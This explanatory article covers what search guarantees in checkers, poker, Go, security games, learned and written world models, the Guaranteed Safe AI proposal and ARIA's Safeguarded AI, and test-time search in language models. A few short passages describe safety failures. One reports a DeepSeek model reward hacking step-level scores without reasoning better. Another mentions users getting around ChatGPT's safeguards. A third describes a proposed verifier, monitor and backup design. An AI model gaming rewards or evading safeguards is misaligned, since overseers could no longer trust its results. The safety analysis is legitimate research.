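With ordinary training, the error rates in complete games were about 22%, 39% and 53%. The Chomp figures cover only positions in which a winning move exists, so every error there gives away a win. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of the 22% may be moves that still win, but more slowly. Other errors were more serious. In one sample game, the program opened in the second column from the right instead of the centre, which turned a won game into a lost one.

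A program that learns by self-play can fail to detect such errors. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 14% of the positions that the solver marked as lost, because the other side also made a mistake. The network then learns from those wins that the positions were good. In Chomp, a variant that gave the network the last three boards instead of one did no better.

The solver helped a lot, but this remedy isn't available for chess and Go, which have no solver. Even with the solver's help, the program didn't always play perfectly. On the 10 × 11 board, it made no mistakes in 60 complete games but chose a wrong move in six of 35 random positions, perhaps because its own play rarely led to such positions.

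The study doesn't measure the error rate of DeepMind's AlphaZero or of KataGo. Its programs trained on 7,000 to 14,000 games each, compared with more than 93 million in KataGo's current training run. The study also can't separate the effects of network size, search and training method, because it covers only three training runs on two games. Still, the analysis that larger programs produce is unproven. For example, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that in KataGo's published opening analysis for the small 9 × 9 Go board, most lines considered draws have stayed draws since 2024, while the evaluations of some other variations have swung widely.

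### Proving part of a Go game

A similar network can help produce a proof if the search has a strict test for when a line of play is finished. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a traditional exercise in which a player must save a group of stones from capture. The paper's program counts a group as safe only if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

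Searching the whole board for every exercise would take far too long. When the program finds a way to save the group, it also records the part of the board that result depends on, called the relevance zone. An enemy move outside the zone doesn't affect that defence, so the program can skip it without weakening the proof. Like alpha-beta pruning and unlike Monte Carlo sampling, this method ignores only moves that cannot change the result. The program still uses an AlphaZero-style network to decide which moves to try first.

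The program solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the Go master Cho Chikun, each within five minutes on one graphics card. Previous methods had solved 11 and then 68. In two of the seven problems Shih and colleagues examined closely, its answer differed from the book's. One answer saved the group of stones but gave up more territory, which is why the book had rejected it. The other was a valid first move in a problem for which the book gave only one solution.

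The network misjudged some rare patterns, as KataGo does. In one problem, it gave a poor move a probability of 24% and a better one 13%. An older version of the solver spent about 300,000 steps on the poor move before proving the answer with the better one. The newer version could reuse patterns it had already proved and needed only 12,566 steps in total. In both cases the network's mistake slowed the solver but didn't affect the answer, as with Chinook's estimates in the checkers proof. However, the proof covers only the safety of one group and doesn't show that saving the group is the best way to win the whole game.

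### When average strength is enough

One reply to the attacks on KataGo is that the positions they exploit almost never arise in normal play. The evidence for this is good, because people had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is against conventional play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won by two games to one with a two-stone handicap (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued at about 17 points. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides a roughly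 equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

How often a program fails depends on who chooses the positions. Suppose a fatal position comes up once in 100,000 ordinary games. Someone who reviews a thousand of those games a year would expect to see it once a century, but an opponent who knows how to reach it could produce it in almost every game. The average failure rate in ordinary games therefore doesn't predict how the program will do against that opponent.

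Average strength is enough for someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, since a rare mistake does little harm and nobody gains by causing one. It is not enough if opponents can profit from finding a weakness, as they could with an automated trading system. Even when nobody is trying to make a program fail, it can do worse in unfamiliar situations. The Connect Four programs chose the best move 79% of the time in their own games but 59% of the time in random positions.

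## What do games supply that most tasks lack, and can it be added?

The guarantees for checkers and poker depend on the games as well as on the search methods. Both games have complete, exact rules. A computer can play out any move exactly, with very little computation, and can tell who has won. The rules limit what an opponent can do, so the worst case is well defined, and both games are small enough for a computation to cover. Most of the work people give general-purpose AI lacks at least one of these conditions. Researchers have tried to supply what is missing by treating a practical problem as a game, by having a program learn or write the rules, and by describing part of the world mathematically.

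### What depends on each condition

Without exact rules, a flawless search can prove something about the wrong game. Hurd and Haworth describe several chess tables with this fault. One program assumed that the winning side always makes the capture that ends a phase of play, so it sometimes overstated the length of a win. Another table was correct only if pawns never promoted to anything but a queen, and this restriction caused an error that a later researcher reported. Everyday language can cause the same problem. In the late 1970s a British computer company defined a processor instruction as "loop while predicate is TRUE". In northern England, where the company made the processor, "while" commonly means "until", which reverses the instruction. Haworth was one of the few people who noticed the problem in time.

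Fast simulation matters because search can involve a huge number of positions, about 10<sup>14</sup> in the forward search for checkers. If each had required a one-second physical experiment, that search would have taken about three million years. For a task that needs such experiments, researchers can run a limited number of real trials or build an approximate simulator. Neither gives a worst-case guarantee for the real task, because the trials won't cover every case and the simulator's errors carry over into the results.

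Schaeffer's team could remove Chinook's estimates from the checkers proof because a program could decide the result at the end of every line of play. If only a person can say whether an answer is good, every line ends in an estimate of that person's opinion, however deep the search goes, and anyone using it could prove at most that the person would approve.

A worst-case guarantee also needs a complete account of what can go wrong. In checkers this is the set of legal replies, and in two-player poker it is the set of possible opposing strategies. Nobody has such an account for an assistant that deals with customers and other companies' software, so people can measure only its average performance on the cases someone has tried. In games with more than two players, even exact rules don't provide a guarantee against every opponent.

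Faster computers and better algorithms can help with only one of the conditions, size. Chess and Go meet the other conditions and remain unsolved only because they are so large. Sometimes a short general argument can replace the search, as it does in the counter game.

| Task | Exact rules | Exact simulation | Result a program can decide | Defined worst case | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | yes | yes | yes | every legal reply | within reach of search and databases |
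| Formal proof | yes | yes, for each step | yes | every case the theorem names | no limit on the search, but a finished proof is usually quick to check |
| Program with a specification | yes, if the programming language has an exact definition | usually | as far as the specification goes | every permitted input | usually too many inputs to list, but a proof can cover them together |
| Hospital scheduling | for working hours, not for emergencies | only with estimated demand | whether a rota obeys the rules, not whether care is good | only if someone sets limits on absence and demand | sometimes within reach |
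| Medical diagnosis | no | no | sometimes, after later tests | no complete list of possible causes | beyond search |
| Legal advice | written laws, which judges interpret | no | no, though a court may decide later | no, because an opponent can raise new arguments | beyond search |

A guarantee can be genuine but narrow, as in hospital scheduling. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses and wants at least two on duty every night, even if any two of the 20 are ill. There are 190 possible pairs, so a program can test a rota against every pair and prove that the rota meets this requirement. The proof doesn't cover a flu outbreak that keeps three nurses at home, and it can't show that two nurses are enough for the ward's patients.

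Even a correct result about a game can fail in use if a program reads it wrongly. According to Hurd and Haworth, the checkers program Kingsrow lost a drawn game at a world computer championship because it misread an endgame database, although the file was intact and its values were correct.

### Treating an attacker as an opponent

Security scheduling supplies a worst case by treating the attacker as an opponent. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later used related programs. In the model, called a security game, each target has a value and the defender chooses the probability of guarding it. The attacker watches the patrols, learns these probabilities and strikes the most attractive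 target.

Suppose one patrol must protect two terminals. The defender loses 3 if an attack on terminal A succeeds, 1 if an attack on terminal B succeeds, and nothing if the attacked terminal is guarded. If the patrol is at A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and *p* from an attack on B. These are equal when *p* is 3/4, so the defender can hold the expected loss to 0.75 whichever terminal the attacker chooses. An equilibrium strategy gives the same kind of guarantee in two-player poker.

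The defender can do better by assuming more about the attacker. Suppose intelligence reports suggest that the attacker values B three times as highly as A. This attacker will still prefer B if the patrol spends just over a quarter of its time at A and the rest at B.

| Share of time at A | Expected loss from an attack on A | Expected loss from an attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| just over 1/4 | about 2.25 | about 0.25 |

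If the reports are right, relying on them cuts the expected loss from 0.75 to about 0.25. If they are wrong and the attacker chooses A, the loss triples. The calculation is correct in both cases, but its usefulness depends on what the defender believes about the attacker. ARMOR relied on security officials to estimate the values for both sides.

Even the cautious schedule gives no protection to a target missing from its list, such as a car park that nobody included. It also assumes that the damage figures are right and that the patrol stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding. Tambe's group found in laboratory games that people playing the attacker often failed to pick the best target, and that schedules that allowed for such mistakes could do better than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The schedules' effectiveness in practice is hard to measure, because attacks are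 so rare that a year without one is little evidence either way.

### Learning the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches ahead without a copy of the rules. It replaces them with three functions that a neural network learns:

- One turns the current position, or the recent images from a video game, into a list of numbers.
- Another takes such a list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward.
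- A third takes a list and predicts which moves are promising and how the game will end.

MuZero then runs a tree search like AlphaZero's, moving from one predicted list to the next. Training only requires the lists to lead to accurate predictions of moves, rewards and results, so they don't have to describe the board and can leave out details that don't affect play. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

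Learning a model makes search possible where nobody has written a simulator, but the search can then establish less. AlphaZero estimates the value of positions, but it generates those positions using the game's actual rules. MuZero is given the legal moves in the actual position, but further ahead its search may include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. Searching longer explores more of the learned model but can't reveal that the model is wrong.

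MuZero also needed a lot of experience under the true rules. A computer could supply this quickly and safely for board games and Atari, but a hospital can't learn the consequences of bad treatment by trying it on millions of patients.

### Writing the rules as a program

A language model can instead write the rules as ordinary code, which people can read and test. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game and records of five games between players who moved at random. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and determines when the game is over and who has won.

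The team turned the recorded games into automatic tests. When the program failed a test, for example by predicting the wrong next position, the model received the error report and wrote a new version. The system kept several versions and usually worked on those that passed the most tests or had received the fewest repairs. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 requests to the model. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function that proposes hidden cards and moves consistent with what a player has seen. Monte Carlo tree search ran 1,000 simulations on the finished program before each move.

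The team tested ten games, including four it had invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. The team compared the system with Gemini choosing its own moves and with the same kind of search using the true rules. The table covers the five games without hidden information. "Generalised" marks the invented variants, and each percentage is the average of the results from playing first and playing second.

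| Game | Accuracy of the written rules on new test moves | Wins against Gemini, out of 200 | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5, with 195 draws | 0 | all draws |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 | 3 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182 | 0 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Generalised chess | 100% | 200 | 189 | 33.5% and 30% |
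| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | 7.5% and 92.5% |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their system beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. Many of the wins were forfeits, mostly because Gemini tried an illegal move. Players were not told which moves were legal, so these wins show that written rules prevent illegal moves but provide little evidence about strategy. The results for Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, because almost none of those wins were forfeits.

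Playing against search with the true rules is a stricter test of the written program. The program lost heavily in backgammon, according to the figures from Lehrach and colleagues, although they describe the two sides as similarly good in every game. The written rules were wrong on fewer than one test move in a thousand, and the figures don't show whether those errors caused the losses. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the program predicted only about three-quarters of the test moves correctly after 500 requests. It forfeited 94% of its games against search with the true rules, yet it counted as beating Gemini because Gemini forfeited nearly every game against it.

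*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strong play from such a program depends on its rules being correct. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows why a perfect test score doesn't establish that they are. To a small board game, he added a rule that the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones.

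A program without this rule could pass the test with 100% accuracy if none of the sample games depended on the rule. It was right about at least 98% of the positions that the search visited. But the positions it got wrong were the ones that decided games, so over 4,800 games a hand-built equivalent scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

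Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm from a missing rule as

c × (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>,

where c is the loss in playing strength, r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, five sample games miss the rule 88% of the time and 100 games miss it 8% of the time. A rule that matters in one random game in 10,000 would escape a test of 2,000 games 82% of the time. KataGo had a similar problem, because ordinary games rarely reached the positions that its attackers aimed for.

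The language models in these experiments, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, correctly wrote down the rules they were told but never worked out the missing one from examples, even when they were given more examples or ones chosen to show it. Lehrach's team gave its model a full description of each game, which may be one reason its programs were so accurate. Many practical tasks have no full description for a model to translate into a program.

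Better tests can catch some of these errors. Aguilar Martín built a deliberately flawed function for working out the hidden state in Beacon, a small hidden-information game. The function passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games but lost every game when used in play. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the flaw. But that player used the true rules, which a game's designer can supply but nobody has for a hospital or an economy.

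### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing conditions is a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want advanced AI to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
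- A safety specification states exactly which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may supply a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

In checkers, these correspond to the rules, the result a player wants to secure, and the proof. The AI system can remain as hard to understand as any language model, because the verifier must approve its outputs before they take effect.

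Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also expect a world model to be easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. They acknowledge that this may not hold in every field.

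Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their proposal by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a description proved consistent with the laws of physics, and verifiers from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. They count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier can at least quantify how much of the range of possible cases it has not covered.

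They also show how doubt about the world model should weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model for n steps should be safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The value of ε comes from evidence about the world, and no proof within the model can establish it. Hurd and Haworth make the same point about chess tables, writing that mathematical proofs "cannot apply directly to the real world".

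### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers the networks far too large to verify. The proposal partly avoids this difficulty, because the verifier can check a network's output, such as a piece of software, instead of the network.

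Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But in a long model, a bad assumption can go unnoticed among thousands of good ones, and a proof may give people more confidence in the model than the evidence supports.

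One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself predict the world well, so accurate enough models should be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read or check them. It also doesn't cover accidental harm, which a system can cause without predicting anything accurately.

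People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The checkers proof covers every legal move by the opponent in this way, but there is no equivalent list of what people might do. If the model includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, a self-driving car may have to crawl past every pavement to be provably safe, but if it leaves out sudden dashes into the road, the proof doesn't cover them.

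The specification is difficult for a different reason. A word such as "harm" has no exact boundary, and whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A simpler measure can stand in for harm in ordinary cases, but a capable system may find ways to score well on it while still causing harm. The proposal's example specification for a medical assistant lists precise diagnoses and effective treatment as goals, but gives no way for a program to check whether the system has achieved them.

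Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two proposals give different results. They point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it is possible to define a collision.

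The strongest reply is that narrow guarantees can be useful by themselves. DNA synthesis shows the difference between a narrow specification and a broad one. The talk criticises an earlier proposal to make synthesis machines prove that their DNA is safe for humans, saying this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requirement is much closer to a rule in a game, because a program can compare a sequence with a list, but it offers no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

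The proposal includes a monitor that looks for signs that events no longer fit the model, and a simpler backup that can then take over. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller in traffic would be dangerous. The monitor and backup protect against some errors in the model, provided that the monitor detects them in time and the backup's own assumptions still hold.

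*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but describes sound models of physical laws as "challenging to construct". The talk's speaker also supports formal verification as one method among several. He objects to the claim that it could replace other work on AI safety, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming verified software at many tasks.

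### The UK programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been developing part of this proposal since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

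Both plans have changed. ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing models and checking proofs. It announced in *Safeguarded AI* that Dalrymple was becoming a technical advisor and that Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, was taking over as director.

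In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on protecting critical systems, beginning with cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, which could protect power grids and water systems. The programme was still accepting applications for cybersecurity projects in September 2026 and is due to end in late 2027.

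Working on software brings the programme closer to tasks that share the conditions of a game, because software has more exact rules than a hospital or an economy. Earlier verified software had also withstood determined attacks. In a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI works inside a sealed environment and produces software with a proof. Only the proven software leaves, so the approach does not depend on proving that the AI itself is safe.

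Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Anyone who relies on a proof also needs evidence that it applies to the version of the system they are using.

The plan includes power grids, medical devices and transport as possible later applications, along with scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy. Where the causes being modelled are uncertain, Ammann suggests verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model are consistent with each other, but checking its predictions would still require data from real outbreaks.

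## How is search used in general-purpose language models, and does it make them reliable?

Search can improve a language model's answers even when nobody has written out the rules of the task. The model can write a long chain of reasoning, answer the same question many times, or explore several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. All three use more test-time compute, the computation done while answering a question. They don't prove that an answer is right, so the user still depends on whatever method is used to check the answer.

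### What thinking time was worth in games

The case for spending more computation on each answer came largely from poker and Go. Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm and later joined OpenAI, spent his first years of research making poker programs bigger by sorting possible hands into more groups. He told the podcast No Priors that his team went from 5,000 groups to 30,000 and then 90,000, and that each new program beat the last.

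In 2015 the team's poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) puts the margin at 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 91 mbb per game. Claudico had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about hard decisions. Brown later said on No Priors that, by his calculations, adding search during play would have helped as much as making the program 100,000 times larger, whereas in three years he had made it about 100 times larger.

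The tables in the paper he cites cover a narrower range, but the effect is still large. In a simplified two-round game, Brown and Sandholm measured an exploitability of 9.1 mbb with 30,000 groups and no search. With search, 200 groups reached 9.6 mbb. In a three-round game, 200 groups with search scored 113 mbb, far better than the 346 mbb for 20,000 groups without it. Both results come from search without the strict guarantee on exploitability. With that guarantee, 200 groups scored 29.9 mbb in the two-round game, better than 2,000 groups without search but worse than 30,000.

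Go programs gained in a similar way. AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on each move, and Brown says it was noticeably weaker than the best humans if it had to move immediately.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search trade off in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs and varied how far some of them searched before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Search takes comparatively little compute because it needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the program for all of them. But the compute used for search adds up if a program plays millions of games, because it has to search again in each one.

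Brown thought language models had the same unused opportunity. In the No Priors interview, he estimated that a leading model cost about $50 million to train and about a penny per answer to run. Developers might increase training budgets another hundredfold before the cost became unrealistic, but they had hardly begun to spend more on each answer. The obstacle was that every game had needed its own search method. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, works for Go but not for poker. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), recorded that February, he still called a general method an open question.

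### One long chain of reasoning

OpenAI trained the language model itself to use the extra time. Its o1 model, announced in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest US high-school students, rose smoothly with more training and with more computation per question. The improvement was on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation.

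OpenAI did not explain the training in detail. A few months later DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a method that produced similar results. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, and a simple program compares the final answers with the known one. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then gives each attempt the score

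(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

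This training raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's first model, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, though nobody had programmed a search. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman describes the same change during the development of o1. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, go back and try another way.

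A model that goes back to try another way is doing a form of search, but no separate program records which lines it has tried or ruled out. The model can abandon a good line for a bad reason and never return to it. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1, the finished model, sometimes writes chains of thought that aren't thorough or get stuck in faulty reasoning.

Longer reasoning helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. Brown's example is a Sudoku puzzle, which anyone could solve eventually by trying possibilities. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking longer. R1's results were also uneven compared with those of V3, a model that DeepSeek built on the same base without this kind of reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3, but it scored slightly lower than V3 on a test of following exact instructions, at 83.3%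 against 86.1%.

The underlying model must also be good enough to benefit. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models failed because longer answers became repetitive without becoming more accurate. A small model already specialised in mathematics did improve, so size isn't the only factor.

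### Voting and scoring

A simpler way to use more computation is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. In his lecture, Brown cites a language model called Minerva, whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this method. The score stopped improving before 100 answers per problem.

Adding more votes stops improving accuracy because a large vote finds the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but a large vote will almost always succeed. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one tempting mistake comes up 45% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong. Voting therefore makes a system more consistent, including on questions it gets wrong.

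DeepSeek-AI and OpenAI report these scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Voting improved every model, but it didn't bring GPT-4o close to the reasoning models. Independent attempts can't build on one another or correct each other's mistakes. On a larger set of competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens (short pieces of text), while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and used 711. A vote of 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than one R1 answer but hardly improved the score. On a test of graduate-level science, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting also works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it usually can't be used for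 essays.

Another option is to have a second model score the attempts and keep the one with the highest score. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93% on AIME, compared with 83% from voting, although the vote used far fewer attempts.

Choosing the best of a model's answers can be harder than generating a good one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs than that and had to choose which to submit. Choosing at random would have scored about 156 points, while choosing with tests and a scoring function scored 213. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without any selection method, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could already write much better programs than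 the system selected under the 50-submission limit, and the higher limit let the contest's own tests identify them.

### Why tree search was hard to apply to text

Unlike voting, tree search can stop work on a poor line of reasoning early and use the time on a better one. In a tree of text, each position is an unfinished answer and each move adds another piece. While developing R1, DeepSeek-AI had the language model mark separate reasoning steps, then ran Monte Carlo tree search with a value model, a network that estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. The team trained both models on the answers that the search found and repeated the process, as AlphaZero does with its games.

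The number of possible continuations was a serious problem for DeepSeek. *DeepSearch* (2025), a later project, uses steps of 256 tokens and allows answers of up to 16,384 tokens, or 64 steps. Even two options at each step would give 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, complete answers. Repetition is also harder to recognise in text than in checkers, where a program can tell that it has reached the same position by another route, because two paragraphs can make the same argument in different words. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each partial answer, but the search could then settle on an answer that was better than its close alternatives and still poor.

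The value model was also hard to train. An unfinished argument may look convincing and lead nowhere, or contain a mistake that the next paragraph corrects. AlphaGo improved because its estimates of positions kept getting better, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text. The team also tried rewarding individual steps, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to earn high scores without reasoning better, a problem known as reward hacking.

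DeepSeek-AI found that tree search could improve answers when the value model was already trained, but it did not find that repeated search could keep improving the model. It says this failure doesn't show that these methods can't work.

Later projects changed what counts as a move. *DeepSearch* applies tree search during training, and its experiments compared moves of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer moves gave the tree fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. Moves of 256 tokens gave the best balance of coverage, stable training and computation.

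*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) describes a program that searches over whole answers rather than partial ones. At each point, the program uses feedback, such as the results of running code, to decide whether to request a new answer or improve an existing one. On difficult programming and engineering tasks, it consistently did better than both repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search. It avoids judging half-finished arguments, but it relies on feedback from outside the model, which many tasks don't provide.

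It is still hard to say which kind of search works best, because a method may perform better simply by using more computation. In their August 2026 survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation so that researchers can compare methods fairly.

All these methods also require a way to test actions without lasting consequences. Brown points out that a robot can simulate a movement and reject it, but can't undo a real movement that has broken something.

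### The limit set by the verifier

A system can keep generating answers until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can only help, though the search takes longer if it rejects some right ones. But most verifiers accept some wrong answers, and extra attempts can't correct for that.

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are right is

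p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 20% of attempts are right (*p*), every right answer passes the check, and 5% of wrong answers also pass (*f*). Then 100 attempts produce 24 accepted answers, 20 right and four wrong, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% of attempts are right, that share falls to 17%.

| Share of attempts that are right | Average attempts until one passes, at *f* = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, at *f* = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, at *f* = 0.5% |
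|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 2% | 17% |

A longer search makes the system more likely to return an answer, but does not make the answer it accepts more likely to be right. The problem is worst on the hardest questions, which are the ones where people most want a long search.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on two collections of short programming tasks. They used each collection's original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

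Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For several models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. This happens whenever the stronger model's first answer is correct more often than the weaker model's accepted answers are.

The share of wrong answers also rose with the number of attempts. To see why, suppose a model has 100 tasks, of which it gets the 50 easy ones right 80% of the time and the 50 hard ones right 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. After one attempt at each task, the system has accepted about 40 right answers and three wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, it ends up with about 58 right answers and 42 wrong ones, because it solves the easy tasks quickly and most of the answers it accepts later are wrong answers to hard tasks.

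Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong answers. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to stop after at most five attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. These limits applied even though the calculation did not count the computation used.

The experiments used human-written tests and models that are now old, and a small group of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. The formula still applies to any system that samples repeatedly from the same model and checks the answers with the same imperfect verifier.

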